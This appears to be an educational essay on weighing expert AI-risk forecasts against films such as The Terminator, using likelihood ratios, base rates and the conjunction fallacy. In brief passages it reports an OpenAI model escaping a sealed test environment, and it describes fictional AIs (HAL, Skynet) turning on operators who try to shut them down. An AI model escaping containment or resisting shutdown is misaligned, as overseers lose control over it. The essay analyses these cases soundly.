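# Expert Opinion and Popular Stories in Judging the Risks of Advanced Technology

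## Two sources of belief about dangerous technology

Few people inspect a reactor, a rocket or an artificial intelligence (AI) system themselves, so most of what they believe about its dangers comes from others. Two important sources are expert assessments and popular stories. An expert assessment is a judgement of how likely or how bad a danger is, made by someone with specialist knowledge of the technology or its risks. A popular story is a narrative for a general audience, with characters and a plot, in which a technology causes or averts harm. Nuclear energy and spaceflight have been the subject of both for decades, long enough for some of the claims to be checked against events. Specialists and storytellers also describe harms from AI, but the worst of these have not happened.

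In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that surveys forecasters, asked a standing panel of specialists how likely an AI-related catastrophe is by 2100. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly.

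In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), the catastrophe is simply part of the plot. The company Cyberdyne Systems builds Skynet, a computer network that gains intelligence and launches a nuclear war. Machines round up the survivors, and in 2029 Skynet sends a cyborg back to 1984 to kill the resistance leader's mother. Cameron got the premise from a fever dream about a metal torso, armed with kitchen knives, dragging itself out of an explosion.

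The panel's answer is a probability, a date and a threshold. The panellists wrote down their reasons, but a median does not describe any single chain of events. The film shows a chain of events without giving its probability, so a viewer who leaves the cinema more worried than before has to estimate that probability unaided, and probably does so without noticing.

The question is practical in late 2026. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) reports that in November five outside experts accepted an AI proof from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI that settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open questions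 in mathematics.

### Four kinds of story

*The Terminator* is fiction made to entertain. James Cameron was free to invent every event in it, and he chose events that would hold an audience. The film might still be evidence of something, but its nuclear war never happened, so it is not a data point.

A true account of an accident can mislead people about probability even when every detail in it is correct. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal, an O-ring, lost its flexibility in the cold. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, the AI-risk researcher Yudkowsky argues that nobody at the time knew which warning would matter, so preventing the explosion would have meant acting on every warning that looked as serious as the O-rings did. The disaster looks easier to prevent when it is told afterwards with the warning signs in order.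 Yudkowsky also describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, based on a real lawsuit over a flood. Of the people given only the information available to the city beforehand, 76% thought a flood so unlikely that no precautions were necessary. Of those who also knew that the flood had happened, 57% thought it so likely that the city was negligent. In a third group, who knew the outcome but were told to guard against hindsight, 56% still found the city negligent.

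A scenario is a step-by-step account of one possible future, written to inform, sometimes as fiction. The institute's panel worked from very short scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Forecasters need descriptions like these because "the risk from AI" is too vague to put a number on without specifying the kind of AI.

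Philosophers' thought experiments are also invented, but philosophers use them to test ideas rather than to make forecasts. Yudkowsky, for example, imagines an explosive called Substance P that would wreck the planet if a strong enough radio signal reached it. A caller asks the world's authority on the substance how strong the signal must be, and gets a confident range of values. The example criticizes a way of questioning experts that invites error, so it doesn't matter that Substance P does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* suggests that the main role of thought experiments in science is to show which ideas are plausible enough to take seriously before the data come in.

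The two sources overlap. A scenario with good characters can attract the audience of a novel, and readers may remember the plot but forget that its author offered it as one possibility among many.

### Four kinds of expert

The phrase "experts say" covers a similar mixture. The people who build a technology know its workings best and often see faults first, but they also have careers and money at stake. Those who study its risks have thought hardest about how it might fail, though people who already consider a danger large are more likely to take up that work. General forecasters are a third group. The best known are the superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term forecasts in scored tournaments but may have no technical background.

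Estimates of AI risk vary widely depending on which experts are asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants, all of them specialists in the field, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Both groups have a fair claim to be called experts, yet the first estimate is more than 160 times the second. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), choosing between such groups is difficult because AI researchers have expertise in AI but not in forecasting, superforecasters have the reverse, and there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight each should get.

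Government officials are another kind of expert, and they have to make decisions about risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026. A panellist can answer "2% or 10%, depending on progress", but an official has to either leave access open or close it, and weigh the harm of being wrong in either direction. Such an order is therefore some evidence of what the government feared, but it is a poor basis for inferring a probability, because a cautious official might act on a 1% risk.

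The panel behind the 2% and 10% figures has computer scientists, economists and technologists among its experts, and its organisers also survey superforecasters and the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

### Probability as degree of belief

A 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 cannot mean that one twenty-first century in ten ends badly, as there is only one. It expresses a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* ties credences to betting: someone with a credence of 0.1 in a claim should be willing to pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. (A ticket on human extinction would be hard to cash, but the idea survives.)

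The betting idea also shows why credences have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.75 that something will happen and 0.30 that it will not. She will pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens, and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it does not. She spends $105 and collects $100 either way, so she is certain to lose $5.

A person's credences can fit together even if the person believes many false things. Two further ideas connect credences to the world. A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, which gives a forecast its starting point. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes, so that events given a 20% chance happen about one time in five. Good forecasting takes more than calibration. In a town where it rains on one day in five, a forecaster who says "20%" every morning is perfectly calibrated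 but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

### How evidence should change a belief

A likelihood ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence is. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence tells us nothing. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, then gives the new belief:

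posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

"Prior" means before considering the evidence, and "posterior" means after. Odds are the ratio of the chance that a claim is true to the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99.

Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, work through a hypothetical case in which 1% of women in a population have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 90% of women with cancer and 9% of women without it, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90/9, or 10. Prior odds of 1 to 99 therefore become posterior odds of 10 to 99, which is a probability of about 9%. Counting the women gives the same answer. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of them test positive. About 89 of the 990 women without cancer also test positive, so only 9 of the roughly 98 positive results come from women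 with cancer.

Most people expect a much higher figure, and studies have repeatedly found that most physicians cannot work it out. When Feufel and colleagues gave 577 medical students two puzzles of this type, about a third solved the one stated in percentages and 68% solved the one stated as counts of people.

A woman's chance of having cancer after a positive result depends as much on how common cancer is in her group as on the test. If 10% of the group have cancer, the same positive result means she has about a 53% chance of having it.

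The rule applies to surveys and films too. If studios would make films about murderous machines whether or not real machines were dangerous, the release of another one has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An account that fits the facts very neatly also calls for caution. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, anyone can invent a hypothesis that accounts for all the available evidence, and only a low prior can rule it out, since the likelihoods alone never will. A competent scriptwriter can likewise adjust a plot until it agrees with everything known so far.

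### Dangers without precedent

Forecasters cannot base a prior for AI catastrophe on past cases, as doctors can for cancer, because no such catastrophe has happened. The years that have passed without one are weak evidence about machines that did not exist in those years. A forecaster can borrow a base rate from a wider class, such as new technologies in general, or cases in which a more capable group met a less capable one. These classes give very different numbers, and choosing between them is a matter of judgement.

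Philosophers have not settled how to choose a prior probability. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that is internally consistent. Objective Bayesians want credences spread evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason to do otherwise, a principle that has long been controversial. This disagreement matters little in most of science, where there is enough evidence to outweigh differences between priors, but it matters when the evidence is weak. Suppose one person starts at 0.1% and another at 10%, and both accept a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. The first ends at about 1% and the second at about 53%, so they still disagree about what to do even though they agree about the evidence.

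People normally learn from experience whose judgment to trust, but they have little experience with the risks of advanced AI. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) draws on the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, who found that expert intuition is valid when the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Weather forecasters get that feedback the next day, but no forecast of an AI catastrophe has come true, and one that runs to 2100 cannot be proved wrong for another seven decades. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) notes that calibration on ordinary questions does not translate well to rare events, so a good record on other questions cannot replace the missing one.

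A forecaster's record on unlikely disasters builds up slowly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. The probability of that outcome is about 37% if 1% was the right figure, and about 90% if the right figure was 0.1%. The likelihood ratio in favour of the lower figure is only about 2.5, so even a hundred forecasts give weak evidence for choosing between two estimates that differ tenfold.

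The existing record of forecasts can also mislead. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) considers forecasts such as the chance of an earthquake within 30 years. After five years, such a forecast can be scored only if an earthquake has happened, because otherwise one may still come. Anyone who scores only the resolved forecasts will see too many events that came early, and may conclude that the forecasters underestimated the risk.

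Very small risk estimates are especially vulnerable to model error, meaning flaws in the reasoning behind them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that an expert's estimate of "one in a billion" holds only if the argument for it is sound, and the chance of a hidden flaw is usually far greater than one in a billion.

Stories suffer from the same shortage of cases. People who live with small hazards tend to treat the worst one they remember as the worst possible. Yudkowsky cites research on flood plains, where managers worried only about losses up to the size of those from recent floods, and he suspects that people underrate the risk of human extinction for the same reason. True accounts of accidents cannot correct this, because extinction would leave no one to write about it. That leaves fiction, whose writers get feedback on how popular their stories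 are rather than how likely. *The Terminator* earned $78 million on a budget of $6.4 million, which is good evidence that audiences liked it but not evidence about the real chance of a Skynet.

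## How fiction selects its dangers, and what it can be evidence of

A screenwriter who wants to frighten an audience with AI can choose from many dangers, but most would make a bad film. The few that reach the cinema have met several criteria, none of which is how likely they are to happen.

### The filter

A plot needs conflict between at least two parties who want incompatible things, so a danger with nobody on the other side is hard to dramatise. The enemy should also be visible, and a program running on ten thousand servers is much harder to film than a metal skeleton with red eyes. In *Storylistening*, Dillon and Craig (2022) note that stories about humanoid robots draw attention away from distributed systems.

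The action in a story has to fit a human scale, so that people can run, hide and fight back within a few days. *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* compares the film *Contagion* (2011) with the COVID-19 pandemic, which began eight years later. Although the film-makers hired Larry Brilliant, who helped to eradicate smallpox, as a consultant, their virus kills 25–30% of the people it infects in every age group, and victims die within 48 hours. COVID-19 killed between 0.005% and 1% of infected people under 70, usually at least two weeks after exposure. One pandemic is a small sample, and a virus as deadly as the film's may be possible, but the differences all suit a two-hour plot. *Contagion* took $136.5 million, and would probably have taken less if its disease had been slower and milder.

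The hero also needs a chance of winning. The machines in *The Matrix* are hostile enough to enslave most of humanity, but the plot needs free humans, so a city of them survives. *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (skluug, 2022) gives the same explanation for Skynet's lack of cunning: if humans stood no chance, there would be no film. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight* points out that in reality the assassin in *Terminator 2* would have killed its target as soon as it had a clear view. Skynet could also have sent a 100-megaton bomb instead.

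Studios then repeat what sells, paying for sequels to their own hits and copying those of other studios. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, worry that Hollywood's stories have spread worldwide, leading people to imagine the same few disasters.

Only one of these four AI dangers passes every test:

| Danger | Enemy | Something to film | Pace | Hero's chance |
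|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile robot army | Yes | Plenty | Battles | Good |
| Sudden extinction by a far more capable machine | Yes, briefly | Very little | Possibly minutes | None |
| Slow loss of human influence | No single one | Meetings | Decades | No decisive moment |
| Dull software fault | None | An error message | Varies | An engineer with a patch |

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom (2002) considers a robot army extremely unlikely to exterminate humanity, at least if the robots are about as capable as people. He takes more seriously an accident in which someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He also describes "whimpers", in which a civilisation drifts gradually and irrevocably away from everything people value. Neither the accident nor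 a whimper would give a film much physical action.

Some stories are exceptions to this filter. In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), everyone dies except the narrator, and Bostrom mentions *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* as stories without the usual happy ending.

News reports can be selective in a similar way. In July 2026 an OpenAI model got out of a test environment that the company's engineers had meant to seal, and reached the data platform Hugging Face. Many reporters wrote that it had "gone rogue". The science writer Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, prefers the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's account, in which OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet. Her account describes a mundane security failure with no villain.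 Ball also dislikes the language of a report that OpenAI commissioned from an independent agency, which described AI agents as "coordinators" and "recruiters" working on "R&D projects". This language presents the agents as the main actors and leaves the company mostly out of the story.

### Good-story bias

Bostrom argues that much of what people hear about the future comes from novels, films and television. If that shapes their sense of what is realistic, they will overrate scenarios that make good stories, because those seem familiar, and dismiss boring ones as far-fetched. He calls this good-story bias. His example of a boring scenario is humanity going extinct suddenly, without warning and with nothing to replace it. This may be much more probable than heroes repelling an invasion of robot warriors, but few people would pay to see a film about it.

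Bostrom's remedy is to shift some credence from dramatic hypotheses to boring ones. This need not make anyone less worried overall. Suppose a woman gives a robot war a 4% chance and all the duller AI disasters together 1%. After correcting for the bias, she might lower the war to 1% and raise the duller disasters to 5%, which would increase her total from 5% to 6%. Bostrom thought the correction might raise the probability we assign to existential risks as a group, so people who cite the bias only to calm fears about AI leave out part of his argument.

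The argument indicates which way to correct, but not by how much. Bostrom also acknowledged that the evidence on how people misjudge risk was ambiguous. Some studies had found that the public overestimates well-publicised dangers, while another was consistent with people estimating risks fairly rationally.

*Beware the science fiction bias* turns the idea into a test with three questions. Could the prediction be the plot of a successful book or film? Would we be living in "interesting" times if it came true? Is it due within the next three or four decades? Three yeses are a reason to be a little more sceptical. "A little" seems right, since a 1961 forecast that people would walk on the Moon within ten years would have got three yeses and been correct.

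Agar and Vilaça approach the same bias through the psychologist Elke Weber's idea of a "finite pool of worry", in which more concern about one danger leaves less for the others. Conservationists see this pattern with animals, where the public cares about the Siberian tiger but hardly at all about the sandy blind mole-rat. Agar and Vilaça similarly call Skynet a charismatic threat and climate change an uncharismatic one.

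People's worry about a danger can change without new evidence. The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a *Cordyceps* fungus infects humans, made many viewers wonder whether that could happen. The series gave them no evidence that it could, and *Scientific American* reported that no species of the relevant genus invades fish, amphibians or mammals. A paper documenting such infections in mice would be a good reason to worry more.

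The distinction is useful but does not show that people worry too much about AI. Agar and Vilaça do not estimate how much worry superintelligence deserves, so their claim that it gets more than its share is a conjecture. They also accept that a film can push concern in the right direction by luck. *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) showed an abrupt ice age that climate scientists do not take seriously, but it drew attention to the real problem of climate change.

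### Yudkowsky's argument against fictional evidence

Bostrom's correction assumes that a story is a distorted forecast, which a careful reader could straighten out. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, doubts that it is a forecast at all. More than half the time, he complains, the first thing people mentioned when he raised the subject of advanced AI was *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. None of them thought the films were true. His argument that the films did harm anyway runs roughly as follows:

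1. Storytelling and forecasting have different requirements, and even the most diligent science fiction writers are storytellers first.
2. A story follows a single course of events, so its author cannot express uncertainty.
3. Most of the work in predicting the future lies in finding which possibilities deserve attention, and starting from a story skips that work.
4. People who start from a story also take over its questions.
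5. A story remains available in the memory of people who reject it, and they reason from it as if it were a precedent.

He concludes that stories are a bad place to begin a discussion of AI.

To show what a story with honest uncertainty would look like, Yudkowsky writes one. Its hero boards an alien spacecraft with a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. It is unreadable, of course. Real authors have to choose the sword. A reader who corrects for happy endings is still left with one path, full of details that nobody had grounds to predict. (Such details can make a story feel more probable when they should make it less so, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.)

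Some mathematics supports the third premise. One bit of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2, enough to halve a field of equally likely candidates. Picking one future out of 2¹⁰⁰, which is about a million million million million million, therefore takes 100 bits. After 98 bits only four candidates remain, and choosing among them is comparatively easy. Someone who starts by asking whether AIs will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is acting as if they already had those 98 bits. Nobody can count possible futures, so the numbers are only illustrative. The argument is also stronger against the capsule scenario than against the general claim that powerful machines might harm people, because a vaguer claim takes far fewer bits to pick out.

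Fiction also shapes the questions people ask. *The Matrix* brings to mind a long war between humans and robots, so people ask who will win rather than how many kinds of artificial mind are possible or what anyone is doing to prevent the war. Yudkowsky notes that journalists ask him whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.* They aren't claiming that it will be like *2001*, but their question still excludes every possibility other than the two films.

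The last premise is about availability, the tendency to judge by whatever comes to mind most easily. People don't believe *The Terminator*, and nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. Yet when Yudkowsky says "Suppose we build a very smart AI", people ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in the film, as if the war had happened on Alpha Centauri. He writes that the film "is not believed, but it is available". Similarly, people who know that the Borg of *Star Trek*, cold half-machine humans in black, are invented still ask whether brain implants will produce Borg, but seldom why an implant would make anyone less kind.

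This premise needs experimental testing more than the others do. Yudkowsky supports it with anecdotes and research on priming, but several famous priming results have since failed to replicate.

Someone once argued that the novelist Vernor Vinge expected little from brain-computer interfaces, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime*, does not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character's injuries as if they were real. He could fairly say that Vinge chose to write Tunç that way, for reasons that might or might not include his best forecast. An author's choice is therefore some evidence about the future, but we still need to ask how much.

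### The likelihood ratio of a film

Take a woman who gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance, which is odds of 1 to 19. She hears that a studio has released a film about a murderous AI. Suppose the chance of such a film is 90% if the danger is real, and also 90% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1:

1/19 × 1 = 1/19

Her estimate should still be 5%. Ten more films on the same terms would also leave it at 5%, because 1 multiplied by itself any number of times is 1.

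History suggests that the true ratio is close to 1, since writers could evidently imagine a disaster for any machine they had and for some that had not been invented. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines to Samuel Butler's 1863 essay *Darwin Amongst the Machines*. Butler was writing some eighty years before the first electronic computers, so he can hardly have been responding to evidence about AI. In a novel of the same year, Jules Verne had a character predict that an immense boiler would one day blow up the earth.

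skluug sees a closer connection: people write stories about AI turning on humanity because AI might in fact turn on humanity. That may well be true. But the reasons that make the idea plausible to a scriptwriter are open to everyone else too. Someone who has already weighed those reasons, and then raises her estimate again because of the film, has counted them twice.

Perhaps the ratio is slightly above 1, because scriptwriters pick up some of what worries scientists. If the chance that such a film gets made is 99% when the danger is real and 90% when it is not, the ratio is 1.1, and her 5% becomes about 5.5%. Repeating this update for each new film would be a mistake, because scriptwriters copy each other, so forty films are closer to one piece of evidence than to forty. Treating them as independent would multiply her odds by about 45 and raise her estimate from 5% to 70%.

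A film is better evidence when someone who worked on it knows things the audience does not. Larry Brilliant's advice gave *Contagion* some value as evidence about pandemics. That value comes from his expert assessment, though, and anyone who can ask him directly will get that assessment without the parts added for the plot.

### "It sounds like science fiction"

People also make the opposite argument, that a danger is not real because it resembles a film. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, urged American policymakers not to act on an imagined future, because "it's science fiction". According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), he called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense". If studios would have made their films whether or not the danger was real, the films cannot count against it either, and odds of 1 to 19 stay at 1 to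 19. Huang also said that the feared scenarios had not materialised, and that some companies hoped for regulations that would benefit them. Those points do bear on the question, so they are a better place to start a reply to him.

H. G. Wells complained in 1897 that if a "poor story-writing man" put the sober probability of human extinction into a tale, every reviewer in London would call it utterly impossible. The discussion under *Current AI harms are also sci-fi* adds that anyone who had dismissed whatever sounded like science fiction would also have dismissed AI harms that have since happened.

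One participant in that discussion thinks resemblance to science fiction does tell us something, and points to faster-than-light ships, teleportation and antigravity, which are common in fiction and nowhere near happening. If most futures in science fiction never arrive, a prediction that resembles them seems less likely to come true. But this base rate belongs in the prior, so a woman who has already taken it into account in reaching her 5% should not lower her estimate for it again. These futures also vary widely in plausibility. Faster-than-light travel conflicts with physics as we know it, whereas Agar and Vilaça, who think people worry too much about superintelligence, concede that superintelligence breaks no known law of physics or logic. The record of science fiction writers can help to answer the separate question of how often they have been right.

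*Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument* goes further and calls the gut reaction an extremely strong argument when properly stated, but still finds the arguments for the risk stronger, or at least equally strong.

Resemblance to a good story has one legitimate use, which is to discount publicity. In September 2026 two people connected with Anthropic posted warnings about human extinction, which drew enormous coverage. Kate Devlin, who studies AI and society at King's College London, told Ball that such claims always do, because they tap into primal fears. Suppose the woman with the 5% estimate had treated the coverage as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, and so raised her estimate to about 21%. If she then learns that the posts would have attracted the same attention whether or not they were well founded, the ratio for the coverage falls to 1 and her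 estimate returns to 5%. Devlin's explanation gives her no reason to go below that.

Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has capitalised on a long history of narratives about intelligent machines. He may be right about why people readily believed the warnings, but familiar stories can help true beliefs spread as well as false ones. He asks a better question about how the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger arrived at a risk of more than 10%, which nobody in the media seemed curious about. The sceptics' most common arguments don't depend on the comparison with fiction. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* reconstructs three of them: one that the subject distracts from present harms, one from human frailty, and one that there will be checkpoints at which people can intervene.

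### What fiction can do

At minimum, fiction can show that an outcome is conceivable. That does little to show it is probable, since teleportation is conceivable too, but a coherent story can refute a claim that something is impossible. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 turns on its crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it takes as a threat to the mission. Although HAL is fictional, the story is a counterexample to some people's belief that a machine would have to hate humans before it turned on them.

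In his reply to Yudkowsky, Wei Dai agrees that fiction can't provide much evidence but thinks it can provide insight. For him, one main form of insight is a hypothesis that a person had never considered and that deserves more than a negligible prior. This is useful because ordinary people, unlike a perfect reasoner, haven't considered most hypotheses. A film about a machine that resists being switched off can give a viewer who had never imagined this a reason to estimate how likely it is, but she has to base the estimate on other evidence.

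A story can also carry an argument. skluug finds in *The Terminator* the argument that people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves, and that this AI may not share their goals. Many people who worry about AI are embarrassed by the film and deny that their concerns resemble it. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that AI risk didn't look much like *Terminator*, and mocked the idea of robots developing "a deep loathing for humanity". skluug checked the scripts and found no such loathing. Skynet attacks because it sees all people as a threat, and in the sequel it fights back when its operators panic and try to shut it down. Serious researchers describe much the same motive, in which a machine removes whatever could stop it from reaching its goals.

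This defence withstands the likelihood-ratio test because it does not rely on the film as evidence. Anyone can examine its two steps without having seen the film. But both steps contain the word "may", so they give a reason to estimate the risk but do not show how large it is.

Films are much better evidence about people than about future technology. A commenter on *Learning from counterfactuals* sees no reason to treat fictional evidence differently from real evidence, as long as nobody confuses what it refers to. In *Star Trek*, starships have very capable computers, but humans remain in command. This is decent evidence that audiences like to see people being useful, since a series about idle humans would probably have done worse, but it reveals little about future computers. The likelihood ratio can be well above 1 for the claim about audiences because they are the ones who choose what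 to watch. Even so, what people enjoy watching may differ from what they want to happen.

Philosophers disagree about whether fiction gives its readers knowledge. Catherine Elgin, in *Fiction as Thought Experiment* (2014), compares a novel to an experiment. An experimenter strips away some factors and controls others so that one feature stands out, and a novelist can do the same with a moral conflict or a kind of injustice. The reader gains understanding, which need not take the form of new facts. Gregory Currie is more cautious in *Imagining and Knowing* (2020). He accepts that people sometimes learn from fiction, but thinks that they overrate authors' insight into psychology, and that the feeling of having learned something may be part of the pretence. He argues that claims about learning from fiction need empirical support.

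The two views are compatible when applied to the risks of technology. A film might help someone understand how a chain of small errors becomes a disaster, as Elgin's account allows, without giving any idea of how often such chains occur. Currie's warning applies to a viewer who leaves feeling that she now knows how often they occur.

Dillon, a literary scholar, and Craig, a former director of the UK Government Office for Science, want governments to use stories more systematically. They call their method storylistening and describe it in a 2021 book of that name. In a post for LSE (2021), they list four functions of stories: offering new points of view, helping people understand collective identities, serving as models to reason with, and anticipating the future. Jane Austen's novels, for instance, model the social rules of the English middle class but leave out war and colonialism. *From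 storytelling and narrative persuasion to storylistening and narrative evidence* distinguishes storylistening from telling stories to persuade, and describes projects on nuclear policy and the uses of space.

They say that a story does not provide scientific knowledge, and they report surprisingly little evidence for the popular belief that reading creates empathy that makes people behave better. They want readers who see a picture of the red-eyed Terminator beside a newspaper article on AI to ask questions, and they warn against hastily concluding that "It's fiction so it's irrelevant" or that the picture is bound to distort the debate.

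Their method depends on whether the particular events of a story scale up to the general points that matter for a decision, a test they call metonymic legitimacy. Applying it is close to estimating a likelihood ratio, which can't be done from the story alone. Their example is Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, who recognised the importance of an early vaccine strategy partly because of *Contagion*. The film also showed people dying within 48 hours and society close to collapse, and he needed epidemiologists to know which of these to plan for.

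## Why a detailed story seems more probable than it is

*Contagion* specifies how its virus spreads, how many victims die and how quickly. These details make the film more convincing, but they also make it less likely that events will happen exactly as shown. The reason is the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The chance that two things both happen cannot exceed the chance that one of them happens, because whenever both happen, that one happens too. For example, a pandemic that kills people within 48 hours cannot be more probable than a pandemic of any kind. Thinking that a combination is more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

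In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether forecasts follow the rule. In April 1982 they asked 245 students to estimate the chances of events in 1983. Some students judged an outcome alone, and others judged it together with a possible cause. In July they put similar questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts.

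| Who judged | Outcome | Outcome alone | Cause added | Cause and outcome together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

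The figures are geometric means, which suit answers that range from below 0.01% to above 50%. In all three rows, respondents gave the longer description a higher estimate, although it covers fewer possible futures. For example, a flood can have many causes besides an earthquake in California. The forecasters, many of whom used scenarios in their work, made the largest error in the table. Their average estimate for the invasion and the diplomatic break together was more than three times their average for the break alone.

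### How a cause makes people break the rule

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is about a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and protested against nuclear power as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. When the researchers removed the description and called her only "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone answered correctly. People had apparently judged how well each answer matched the description, and adding feminism improved the match.

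The details of a plot are more often connected by cause and effect. Another experiment concerned a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of men in British Columbia. Of 115 students, 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the researchers changed the first option to Mr F. having had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr G. being over 55, the error rate fell to 29%. The conjunction rule applies to both versions, but only Mr F.'s age helps to explain his heart attack.

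Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is when they assume its cause has happened. An invasion of Poland would have made a diplomatic break quite likely. The forecasters also had to allow for the small chance of an invasion, but the higher probability of a break after an invasion may have served as an anchor, a starting point that pulled up their final estimate.

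Adding a motive has a similar effect. Students read about John P., a mild, secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked four possible conclusions of a police investigation. One list included "Mr. P. killed one of his employees", and 23% of the students who saw it ranked the killing as more likely than his being a drug addict. When a second list added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, the share rose to 50%. The researchers found that a motive has the most effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and is not the first thing to come to mind. Good thriller writers look for such motives. A computer network starting a nuclear war sounds far-fetched until the viewer of *The Terminator* learns that the network sees all people as a threat.

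Expert knowledge did little to prevent this error. Researchers described patients to 103 doctors and asked which symptoms were likely. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath but very rarely partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked a typical symptom combined with an unlikely one as more likely than the unlikely one alone. Training in statistics helped when people saw both statements about Linda together and the overlap was plain, though 36% of trained graduate students still got it wrong. It made no difference when people saw only one statement. Someone reading a scenario is usually in the same position, because they have no shorter version to compare it with.

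### What comes easily to mind

Availability, the habit of judging by what comes to mind most easily, can also make people break the conjunction rule. When Tversky and Kahneman gave students 60 seconds to list seven-letter words, the students produced an average of 6.4 ending in "-ing" but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so the second list should have been at least as easy to fill. Other students estimated how many such words they would find in four pages of a novel, and their median guesses were 13.4 for "-ing" and 4.7 for "n" as the sixth letter.

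A robot uprising is only one of the ways in which AI could harm people, but it is the easiest to recall. Ease of recall is usually a sensible guide to how common something is, because people remember better what they meet more often. Films weaken that connection by giving audiences vivid memories of events that never happened. Experiments on persuasion could measure how far this changes beliefs about AI.

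Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, depending partly on how easy it is to picture. Psychologists have found that imagining an illness can raise people's sense that they might catch it if the illness is easy to picture, and lower it if the illness is hard to picture. If the same is true of technology, asking people to imagine a robot attack might make them more worried, while asking them to imagine a slow loss of human influence might make them less worried.

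### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Scenario consultants say managers will be less overconfident if they imagine a wider range of futures than usual and write a full story about how each might come about. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent some twenty years scoring political experts' forecasts, tried the technique on those experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

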